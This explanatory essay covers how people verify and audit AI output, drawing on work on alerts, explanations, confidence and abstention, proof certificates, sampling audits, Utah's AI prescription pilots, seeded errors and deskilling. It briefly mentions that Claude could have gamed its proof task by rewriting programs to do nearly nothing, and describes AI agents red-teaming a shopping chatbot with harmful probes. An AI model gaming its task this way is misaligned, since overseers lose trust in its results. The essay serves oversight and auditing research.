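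An alert works better when it leads to new evidence, as it did when Njeri picked up her stethoscope. In Germany, when a radiologist accepted an alert, the scan went to a conference of several radiologists, and only half of these women were recalled for further tests. The conference limited the harm a radiologist could do by wrongly deferring to the software. When a clinical officer changes a prescription after a wrong red alert, no conference reviews the change.

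Both Penda and the German researchers also counted what happened after an alert. Counting alerts alone would not have shown Penda that clinicians were ignoring the red ones. For comparison, Penda used the silent version to measure how many problems clinicians left unresolved when they saw no alerts.

The systems differ greatly in how often they interrupt. At the end of the 2025 study, about a third of visits with AI Consult still began with a red signal, whereas the German safety net appeared in fewer than one scan in 100. Radiologists reading a mammogram have a narrow question that a biopsy can often answer, so developers can test where to set the threshold. Primary care has no single test that shows whether an alert was right, which makes it harder to decide how often the software should interrupt.

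## How should a system present its output so that a person can verify it?

Most machine output cannot be confirmed by a test as decisive as a biopsy, so the person who receives it can accept it, check it or redo the work. Because accepting takes no effort, people are likely to check only when checking is much easier than redoing the work and the screen gives them evidence they can test.

### What a check costs

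Suppose an AI-written medication note gives a dose as "340 mg, at 5 mg per kilogram for 68 kilograms" and also states "no history of bleeding". A nurse can confirm the multiplication and look up the patient's weight in a few seconds. To confirm the bleeding history, she would have to read the whole chart, which is the work the software should have saved her. She will probably check the dose calculation and accept the statement about bleeding, although an error there could do just as much harm.

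According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues found in five studies, with 731 participants in total, that explanations reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task. This suggests that an explanation helps by shortening the check, and that one that takes as long to work through as the task itself is of little use.

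The size of an output also affects how easily a person can verify it. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) cites several studies in which users struggled with proposals that were too large or too hard to verify, and it treats a proposal's complexity as a burden on the user. One remedy is to split the output. *AI Watchdog* describes a tool that broke data analyses into subgoals and assumptions that users could edit, which made the results easier to verify and correct. But a person who checks each part separately can miss a problem in how they combine, even when each part is correct on its own. For example, a nurse who approves two drugs on separate lines may not notice that they are dangerous together.

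### Explanations and highlighted data

Designers often add an explanation to an answer that is hard to check. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this design "recommend and defend", because the system gives an answer and then gives reasons for it. But the system also produces reasons for wrong answers, so a reader who asks only whether the reasons sound plausible will be more inclined to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong.

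A system can highlight the words or measurements that most influenced its output. This can expose a bad reason, such as a blood test from the wrong week, but not missing data, such as the dialysis catheter in Henderson. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier fact-checking research in which highlights and examples had little effect on people's ability to judge claims, but could lead them to follow advice that was demonstrably wrong. In a test with nurses, annotations also did not protect them from wrong predictions.

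Explanations and other interventions have a mixed record of helping people decide when to rely on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The interventions improved these decisions in seven studies, made them worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. This is weak evidence about how specialists would respond, because 20 of the 22 studies used novices and the count gives small studies as much weight as large ones.

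### Evidence within reach

Warren and colleagues tested explanations and evidence together. They showed 208 people eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score. Some participants saw reasons for the verdict, others saw reasons for the certainty score, and the rest saw neither. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents in the same window. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

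In earlier studies, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on links to outside sources. In this study, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure, but it affected how much evidence people read. Of those given no explanation, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those given one. Some participants evidently relied on the explanation instead of the evidence.

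A hospital should not expect results this good. The participants had up to five minutes for each claim and lost nothing by choosing "do more research", whereas a nurse who chooses it keeps a patient waiting. The researchers had also supplied the documents and described them as reasonably reliable. When a language model picks its own citations, the evidence can mislead people, as it misled some of the dermatology physicians.

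Still, the experiment supports designing systems to show the original evidence next to the statement it supports. For "no history of bleeding", the software could list the records it searched and the years they cover. The nurse could then see at once that it had no records from before 2019, though she could not confirm the statement itself.

### Confidence and abstention

A system can also show a confidence level for each result, so that people know which results to check most carefully. This works only if the confidence levels are *calibrated*, meaning that results marked 90 percent are right about 90 percent of the time.

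People respond to a confidence score even when it doesn't predict whether the AI is right. Participants in the fact-checking experiment used 63 percent of the high-certainty verdicts and 47 percent of the low-certainty ones, although Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at both levels. The score, which measured how the model divided probability between "true" and "false", was also hard to interpret. The system called the windmill claim false with 31 percent certainty, and anyone who read that as a probability would have concluded that the claim was probably true.

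A system with calibrated confidence can *abstain* when its confidence in an answer is below a set threshold, giving no answer and sending the case to a person.

| Stated confidence | X-rays | Errors if the machine decides | Errors if the radiologist decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 6 | 12 |
| 90% | 300 | 30 | 24 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 76 | 56 |

If the hospital sets the threshold at 80 percent, the radiologist reads only the 100 least certain X-rays. The total is then 6 + 30 + 20 = 56 errors, the same as if she had read all 1,000 herself. With a threshold of 95 percent, she reads 400 and the total falls to 50, so the additional 300 readings prevent six errors.

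Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a reading costs. The system should send a case to the person when

1 − confidence > the person's error rate on such cases + (cost of a review / cost of an error)

For the middle group, the left side is 10 percent and the radiologist's error rate is 8 percent. If a review is 1 percent as bad as an error, the right side is 9 percent and she should read those X-rays. If it is 3 percent as bad, the right side is 11 percent and the machine should decide.

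Abstention also lets the radiologist read the difficult cases without a suggestion to anchor her. Its weakness is that when the machine is confident, nobody checks the results it gets wrong. If the results marked 99 percent are right only 95 percent of the time, the machine makes 30 errors in that group instead of 6, and neither threshold catches any of them. Missing information can cause this overconfidence, because a model can't lower its confidence in response to a fact it never received.

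### Making people think before they see the advice

*Cognitive forcing* makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, whereas the designs described so far make checking easier. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives another example, a rule that physicians must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

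In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI advice by making people answer or wait before they saw the machine's recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary recommendations with explanations did, but users tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The interventions did especially badly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing may have failed there because a pause gives people time but no new evidence, and they cannot quickly verify a forecast that a patient will become violent, although the study did not isolate the cause. The diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues also found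 no clear advantage in having physicians answer first.

One refinement is to show people part of the AI's solution and have them finish it. In a study that *AI Watchdog* also cites, people relied less on incorrect answers with this approach than with no explanation. Showing the complete solution reduced this reliance further, perhaps because a solution is easier to check when every step is visible.

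Users' dislike of forced pauses is a practical problem because staff may find ways around them. A hospital might do better to reserve these pauses for a few decisions in which an error would be grave and the person has something to examine during that time.

### Predicted consequences instead of a recommendation

A display can also leave out the recommendation. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, illustrate this with a diabetic patient. In the standard design, the software recommends starting insulin, and the clinician either accepts this or overrides it with her own decision. If she overrides it, she is largely working without the software, though its recommendation may still influence her.

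In the alternative design, the software predicts outcomes under each treatment, such as the patient's future blood test results and risk of a heart attack, but doesn't choose a treatment. The clinician and the patient discuss the predictions and decide together. A patient who drives for a living might accept a somewhat higher long-term risk to avoid episodes of low blood sugar. Software that only recommends insulin can't take this into account unless someone has entered it in the record.

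Predictions are also easier to check later than recommendations. A clinician can compare a patient's predicted blood sugar level with the real one three months later, and after a few hundred patients the hospital will know how far off the predictions usually are, though only for the treatments that patients received. A recommendation to start insulin is harder to check because nobody can observe what would have happened if the patient had not started it.

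Lawton and colleagues propose this design but did not test it, and it has some problems. Software that learns from past records may wrongly show insulin as harmful because doctors gave it to sicker patients, and the clinician can't detect this error from the screen. If one treatment has the best number in every row, the display also effectively recommends that treatment.

### Evidence for and against

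Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed a related design in 2023 called *evaluative AI*. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as presenting competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each. A nurse who suspects that something other than sepsis is causing a patient's low blood pressure could enter that cause. The software would list the findings in the record that fit it and those that do not, then do the same for sepsis. The nurse would choose which hypotheses to examine and make the judgement herself.

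Showing a person evidence without a recommendation requires more effort from them than giving a recommendation does. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) measured the drawbacks and benefits with 290 participants. Each person saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, first in ten practice rounds with feedback and then in ten without. One group had no AI. A second received yes-or-no recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. A third received recommendations with explanations, and a fourth received recommendations with tools for exploring alternatives. The fifth could explore evidence and uncertainty but got no recommendation.

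Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People without a recommendation were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with a plain recommendation. On these figures alone, evaluative AI does not seem worth the extra time.

Benk and Miller argue that accuracy hides a difference in how people decided. They used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell the two kinds of case apart (*d′*) from the amount of evidence the person demands before answering yes (*c*, the criterion):

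d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a rate to a position on a bell curve, with 50 percent at zero. The hit rate is the share of real themes that the person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of absent themes they accept. Compared with people who had no AI, those given only a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower, and those given a recommendation and an explanation had one 0.34 lower, meaning that both groups said yes on less evidence. People whose AI gave no recommendation had a criterion 0.09 lower, which could have been chance. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from absent ones, but their criterion shifted just as much.

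This is evidence that recommendations change people's standards, and that explanations can strengthen the effect. Whether the change is harmful depends on the task. The participants were very reluctant to say yes at baseline, with a criterion of 1.16, where 0 means no leaning either way. If d′ were 1.5, lowering the criterion from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the hit rate from 34 to 47 percent and the false alarm rate from 3 to 6 percent. Those false alarms could lead a forensic analyst to accuse innocent people, but the same shift might well be an improvement for a nurse looking for sepsis.

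The advantage over a plain recommendation is also uncertain. The two criteria differed by only 0.10, which could be due to chance, and the participants were lay people doing word puzzles. Evaluative AI may preserve people's own standards, as Benk and Miller conclude, but the experiment did not show that it improves decisions, and people clearly took longer with it.

### Proofs that a machine can check

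Some answers can come with a *certificate*, extra material that makes them easy to check even if they were hard to find. For example, discovering that 8,051 is not a prime number takes some work, but anyone given the certificate 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies this idea to computer security. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. People had rarely attempted such proofs because they took so long. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

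*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem turned fuzz tests into theorems for Claude to prove. Many software libraries already have fuzz tests, small programs that feed the library random data to see whether it crashes, but these can try only some of the possible inputs. Each theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, with no memory errors or failed internal checks. Claude wrote a proof in a formal language called Rocq, and a separate program checked every step. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the new version. Because Claude could have cheated by rewriting a program to do almost nothing and never crash, the developers penalised patches and audited them.

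The proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines, but people need to review essentially none of them, because a checking program accepts a proof only if every step is valid, no matter how unreliable the model that wrote it is. People still have to trust that program, the computer it runs on, and the mathematical models of the processor and operating system. Above all, someone has to judge whether the theorem states the right property.

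### Is it the right property?

Lim and colleagues constructed an example to show how a valid proof can mislead. A library lets a program open a stream of data, read from it and close it. The fuzz test opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and a prover can establish that this never crashes. But suppose a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more. The library checks the request against the full length of the stream instead of the 24 bytes that remain, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The theorem covers only a single read, although reading in pieces is a normal use of such a library.

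The reviewer now has much less to check, since the test in this example is only nine lines long. But she has to notice that it never reads twice, and people are bad at noticing what is missing. Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz tests with "verification harnesses", which cover every legal order of calls to the library. They have published harnesses for 29 libraries, but these are harder to prove because the sequences of calls can be arbitrarily long.

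Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "verified" and instead name the properties someone has proved. When proofs took years, readers could assume that experts had chosen a meaningful property, because their reputations depended on it. Readers can't assume this when a model produces proofs in bulk. A "verified" infusion pump, for example, might provably never exceed its maximum dose but still overdose a child, because the manufacturer set that maximum for adults.

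Translating a formal statement back into ordinary language can make it easier for a person to judge. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the formal statement requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In the paper's method, one AI model translates the formal statement into plain English, and a second compares the translation with the original request. The first model must not see the request, because a model that knows the request tends to read it into the statement, much as a draft anchors a human reviewer.

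Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four formal languages. Averaged over correct and faulty statements, the method's accuracy was 88 to 93 percent, compared with 83 to 89 percent for a single model given both texts and a list of common mismatches. But for Lean, the method caught 88 percent of the faulty statements, while the single model caught 96 percent. The method's higher average came from raising fewer false alarms. In a final check on safety-critical software, missing more faults could outweigh that benefit. The experiment used AI judges throughout, so it did not measure how well people spot a mismatch in the plain-English version.

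*Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that no program can determine on its own whether a specification is correct, because only the user knows what they meant. It recommends getting as many correct specifications as possible from each question put to the user, and describes a tool called TiCoder that uses tests to do this. A concrete example is often the easiest thing to check. Someone who could not read the formal definition of sorting can say immediately that 3, 1, 3 should become 1, 3, 3, and that answer rules out the empty list as a correct output.

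## How can a person audit work too plentiful to check item by item?

A computer can check every step of a 600,000-line proof, but most machine output doesn't come with a proof that a computer can check. When there is too much output for people to read, they can still audit a sample.

### From checking a case to auditing a system

AI shopping assistants, for example, now hold more conversations than people can review one by one. Shoppers can ask them almost anything, and Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, point out that a fixed pool of auditors cannot keep pace with such a system. If an assistant held 100,000 conversations a day and a reviewer needed two minutes to read each one, reading them all would take about 3,300 hours, the work of more than 400 people on eight-hour days.

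An auditor checks a sample of the machine's results to estimate how often it is wrong and in what kinds of cases. She also needs the power to halt the machine or limit what it is used for. For example, if she finds three wrong doses, all for children, she can stop the software from calculating doses for children, while a nurse checking whether one dose is right would only correct that dose.

Auditing protects later patients better than current ones, because any errors outside the sample have already taken effect. This makes it a poor substitute for a final check where a single error can kill, as in a blood transfusion. It suits work where most errors are mild and someone can still correct them.

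### How many cases to read

Suppose the machine gets a share p of its results wrong, and the auditor reads n results chosen at random. Each result is correct with probability 1 − p, so all n are correct with probability (1 − p)^n. This gives

chance of meeting at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of results are wrong, an auditor has to read a random sample of 299 for a 95 percent chance that it includes at least one error. A sample that size is about as informative for ten million results as for ten thousand, so auditing remains feasible when there are too many results to check individually.

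But an auditor can miss errors in the results she checks. If she notices only 60 percent of errors, p in the formula becomes 0.6 × 1 percent, and she needs to check about 498 results.

| Machine's error rate | Results to read if she notices every error | Results to read if she notices 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The last row is discouraging for safety-critical work, where one fatal error in 1,000 might be far too many. An auditor could read 2,000 results and still have a fair chance of seeing no fatal errors.

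After an audit, the auditor knows the number of results checked, n, and wants to estimate the error rate, p. If she found no errors, she can calculate how high p could be before a clean sample became implausible. Setting the probability of a clean sample, (1 − p)^n, to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is known as the *rule of three*. For a clean sample of 300, the bound is 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 samples of that size would be clean. With one error in the sample, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

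The organisation should decide before the audit how many errors will halt the machine, or it will be tempted to explain away whatever the auditor finds. Suppose a hospital can tolerate a 1 percent error rate and halts the software if an auditor finds seven or more errors in 300 results. The hospital would halt software with a 1 percent error rate about 3 percent of the time, by chance, and software with a 4 percent error rate about 95 percent of the time.

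### Sampling where the risk is

With a purely random sample, an auditor spends most of her time on easy cases. Suppose an app issues 10,000 prescriptions, 1,000 of them to patients who take other medicines. It gets 5 percent of those 1,000 wrong, but only 0.2 percent of the other 9,000. If the auditor reads 300 prescriptions at random, she can expect about two to be wrong. If she reads 200 from the risky group and 100 from the rest, she can expect about ten, which is enough to start seeing a pattern.

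She then has to correct for sampling more heavily where errors are common. Ten errors in 300 prescriptions is 3.3 percent, but the app's true error rate is 0.68 percent. She can correct for this by estimating each group's error rate separately and weighting it by the group's share of all prescriptions. If she found ten errors in the risky group and none in the other, the estimate would be 0.1 × 5 percent + 0.9 × 0 percent = 0.5 percent.

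The auditor still needs to check some routine cases, because whoever decided which cases were risky may have been wrong. If a sample of 100 routine cases contains no errors, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 3 percent by the rule of three, which would mean 270 undetected wrong prescriptions.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is now testing a staged version of this with an AI that prescribes acne treatments. The app, made by the New York company Nolla Health, photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and scores the acne's severity, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. It refers severe cases to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the app serves adults, offers only topical treatments and chooses only from pre-approved treatment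 pathways. The pilot runs until October 5, 2027, and human review loosens in three stages.

1. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient receives it.
2. The AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterward, up to the 500th.
3. A physician reviews a weekly sample.

The first stage is a final check on each case, and the other two are audits. (ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, which could mean 600 in total, but this would barely change the arithmetic.)

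If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 3 percent. If they find none in 500, the bound falls to about 0.6 percent, or six wrong prescriptions in every 1,000, which may well be good enough for a skin cream.

These bounds assume that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 60 percent, the bounds rise to 5 percent and 1 percent. Physicians who see only the photographs and answers will also miss errors caused by something the patient left out, such as a pregnancy that rules out certain creams.

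The bounds also assume that later cases resemble earlier ones. The first people to sign up for a new app may be unusually healthy, and the company may update its model after the 500th prescription. A clean record for the old version would then be weak evidence about the new one.

The larger the weekly sample, the sooner the third stage would reveal a problem. Suppose the physician reads 50 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 1 percent. She has a 39 percent chance of coming across an error each week, and needs six weeks to read 299 cases. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 60 patients will have received a wrong one by then.

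The first stage is unlikely to be free of disagreements. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If they disagree with close to 4 percent, the chance of 100 cases in a row without a disagreement is about one in 60. The reviewers therefore need a rule for deciding which disagreements count as errors, since two good dermatologists can also choose different creams.

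One benchmark comes from an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. This agreement is reassuring, but it can't reveal mistakes that the clinicians and the AI share. Changes to the pilot included dropping one drug from the list, which slightly narrowed what the AI could do.

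It also matters who employs the auditors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the results from Doctronic's first five months came from the company's own physicians, and that the state has since started an independent review. For the acne pilot, the state's contract with Nolla Health lets the company give state-vetted outside auditors patient data with names and other identifying details removed (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

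### Measuring the auditors with seeded errors

When an auditor reports no errors, the machine may be working well, or she may be missing some. One way to find out is to add known errors, called *seeded errors*, to the work she checks and count how many she catches.

Airports audit baggage screeners with *threat image projection*. Real bombs are so rare in luggage that a screener could work for years without seeing one, so airports can't measure screeners' performance from real cases alone.

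1. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to one of them.
2. The screener either reports a threat or clears the bag.
3. The software then reveals that the threat was artificial and records a hit or a miss.
4. Supervisors look at each screener's results over weeks or months, including which kinds of threat they miss.

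Suppose a screener catches 160 of 200 artificial threats, or 80 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 85 percent, so a colleague's score of 83 percent is only weak evidence of greater skill. If the same screener caught 95 of 100 guns but only 65 of 100 bombs, the supervisor would know to train them on bombs. Artificial threats also make targets less rare, which helps because attention fades when there is little to find. But screeners may learn to recognise the software's images, and a real bomber can pack a bag that looks like none of them. Supervisors also have to count false alarms, because a screener could catch every threat by stopping every bag.

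The same method would work for prescriptions. A clinic could add invented patients to the queue for retrospective review, some prescribed the wrong strength of cream or a treatment they are allergic to. If the review happens before patients receive their medicine, the software would also have to cancel any invented prescription the physician approved, so that it never reached a pharmacy.

The auditor can then use the catch rate to correct the error count. If a physician catches 60 of 100 seeded errors and finds 12 real ones in 1,000 prescriptions, the best estimate is 12 / 0.6 = 20 real errors, or 2 percent instead of 1.2 percent. This works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are too easy, the catch rate will overstate how well the physician finds real errors.

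A catch rate of 60 percent is not too pessimistic. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, 55 percent of participants noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, 55 percent noticed a documented allergy, and 60 percent noticed that the name on the wristband did not match the record. Participants completed a median of only one of the seven double-check steps.

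### Independent and primed double-checks

Hospitals have long relied on a second person to catch medication errors, and their experience suggests that adding a second auditor may achieve little. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works from the original order without hearing the first nurse's conclusion. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information beforehand, for example by saying "this is the 5 milligrams of morphine".

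At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses and explained in detail how to do one. The nurses did a primed check for 92.5 percent of them and an independent check for 1 percent. The error rate, which counted departures from hospital procedure, was about the same with a double-check (72 per 100 doses) as without a complete one (71 per 100). Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

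When double-checking was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for doses they did not. Nurses may have asked for a check when they had a doubt, which gave their colleague something specific to look for. However, the checks were not randomly assigned, so the doses or the nurses may have differed in other ways.

Nurses have understandable reasons for priming. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes second checks as "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and the colleagues to do them properly, and saw little point in repeating a check on a familiar drug. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An auditor reading her 400th acne prescription could easily think the same way.

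It is less clear how much independent checking would help if nurses practised it. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates, and only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones. In a later randomised simulation with 82 nurses, independent double-checks caught 78 percent of seeded errors and single checks caught 66 percent, but only nurses with at least five years of experience benefited. Less experienced nurses seemed to make less effort when they knew a colleague would check after them.

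*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order and look at the first nurse's work only after finishing. The equivalent for auditors is *blind re-review*, in which a second auditor judges some of the same cases without seeing the first auditor's verdict. For the acne pilot, a second physician could also choose a treatment based on the photographs and history before seeing what the AI prescribed.

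Blind re-review also makes it possible to estimate how many errors both auditors missed. Suppose the first auditor finds 12 errors in a batch, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first auditor caught 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60 percent. Her 12 errors would then be 60 percent of the total, so the batch contains about 20. Together the auditors found 16, which leaves about 4 that neither saw. If the batch also contains errors of a kind that neither auditor can see, the true number is higher, because those errors don't affect the calculation.

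### AI agents that help the auditor

Random samples give good estimates of how often a machine fails in ordinary use, but they rarely include unusual failures. Auditors can look for those by testing the machine with difficult requests. Park and colleagues built a workflow for this, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, in which AI agents help a person test a shopping chatbot.

| Activity | AI agent | Person |
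|---|---|---|
| Explore | Proposes probes, each with a strategy and a reason | Uses, edits or ignores them |
| Inspect | No role | Reads the chatbot's answer and decides what to try next |
| Reflect | Flags possible failures, with a type and a severity | Confirms or dismisses each flag |
| Report | Drafts a report | Edits and submits it |
| Synthesise | Groups the reports from many audits | No review of each grouping |
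| Review | No role | Decides which findings matter |

In one probe, an invented shopper whose mother could no longer afford her medication asked which supplements could replace it for managing her blood sugar. An answer that recommended a herbal product as a treatment would be a safety failure.

The researchers tested the workflow with 71 students, most of whom had never done this kind of testing. Each student audited the chatbot for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them, in an order that varied between students. The average share of probes that produced a failure was 4.0 percent without the agents and 14.2 percent with them. These rates come from deliberate attacks and don't measure how often ordinary shoppers get bad answers. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 found no failures either way.

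With the agents, students tried an average of 3.3 attack strategies each instead of 2.5, but as a group they had already covered every strategy without help. Some found that the suggestions helped them get started, while others noticed that their own probes began to resemble the AI's.

Part of the higher success rate may reflect a change in the students' judgement, because the students decided whether an attack had succeeded. Even the probes they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with the agents and 4.4 percent without them. The students may have learned from the agents' suggestions, and they may also have become more willing to call an answer a failure after an agent had flagged it. Separating these two effects would require experts to judge the same conversations without knowing which ones involved the agents.

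The flagging agent, called the Detector, reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges. The students' final judgements counted only 51 of the 310 as successful attacks, so they did not accept every flag. They were less critical of the details, and when the Detector flagged a failure, their label for its type matched the Detector's 96 percent of the time. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged, and one student admitted to spending little time thinking about them. An auditor who works this way for a long time may also lose the skill to find failures unaided.

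These results support using agents to propose probes more than to judge the answers. A bad suggestion wastes one attempt, whereas a wrong verdict can go straight into the report. It would be safer for the auditor to record her own verdict before seeing the Detector's, as in blind re-review.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI systems for online retail. One said the job was now "to manage the red teaming agents", the AI systems that carry out the attacks. The professionals wanted to know what the audit had covered, whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix, and whether the agents were up to date. The agents in this study may have shared the chatbot's blind spots, since they all ran on versions of the same model, Gemini 2.5.

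Updating the agents can also distort the audit results. If an audit finds fewer failures in June than in May, the chatbot may have improved, or a new version of the Detector may be missing more of them. An organisation can tell which by running each new version of the Detector on the same set of conversations with known failures before trusting the June figure.

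## How do people keep the skill to check?

An auditor who can spot a wrong prescription usually learned how by prescribing. Once a machine handles the routine cases, people get less of the practice that made them good checkers, as Bainbridge warned of process plants in 1983. A nurse who only approves calculated doses, for example, doesn't learn where doses go wrong from her own slips, as she would if she calculated them every day. A tool can therefore improve results today while weakening the checks that people have to make without it next year. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, call this skill *verification capacity*, the ability to detect a given kind of error without the machine's help.

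Loss of skill is easy to confuse with the immediate effect of removing a tool. If a hospital switches off its software for a day and doctors find fewer tumours, this may only show how much the software was contributing. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls this immediate effect the "tool-removal cost". To measure a loss of skill, researchers have to compare how people perform unaided after using the tool with how they would have performed unaided if they had practised without it.

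### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The same doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for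 the patients' age and sex made little difference.

However, the doctors' workload changed at about the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in a reaction for Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this increase may have affected the result. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, since the records lacked a reason for more than a third of the examinations. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, as would be expected if their earlier rates were partly luck.

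In the later period, the doctors' detection rate with the AI was 25.3 percent, lower than the 28.4 percent they had achieved without any AI a few months earlier. Loss of skill could explain the lower rate if it also affected the doctors when they used the AI, but so could busier days or different patients.

Later studies have not found the same drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. The odds ratio was 0.93 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 in Poland. If the two measures of detection are comparable, a loss as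 large as the Polish one is unlikely among these doctors, but a smaller one is possible. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, which could be chance. They were still learning during the trial, which ran from November 2021 to June 2025, and their learning could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Even a temporary effect would matter in an outage, because staff would have been using the AI until it failed, much like the doctors in Poland.

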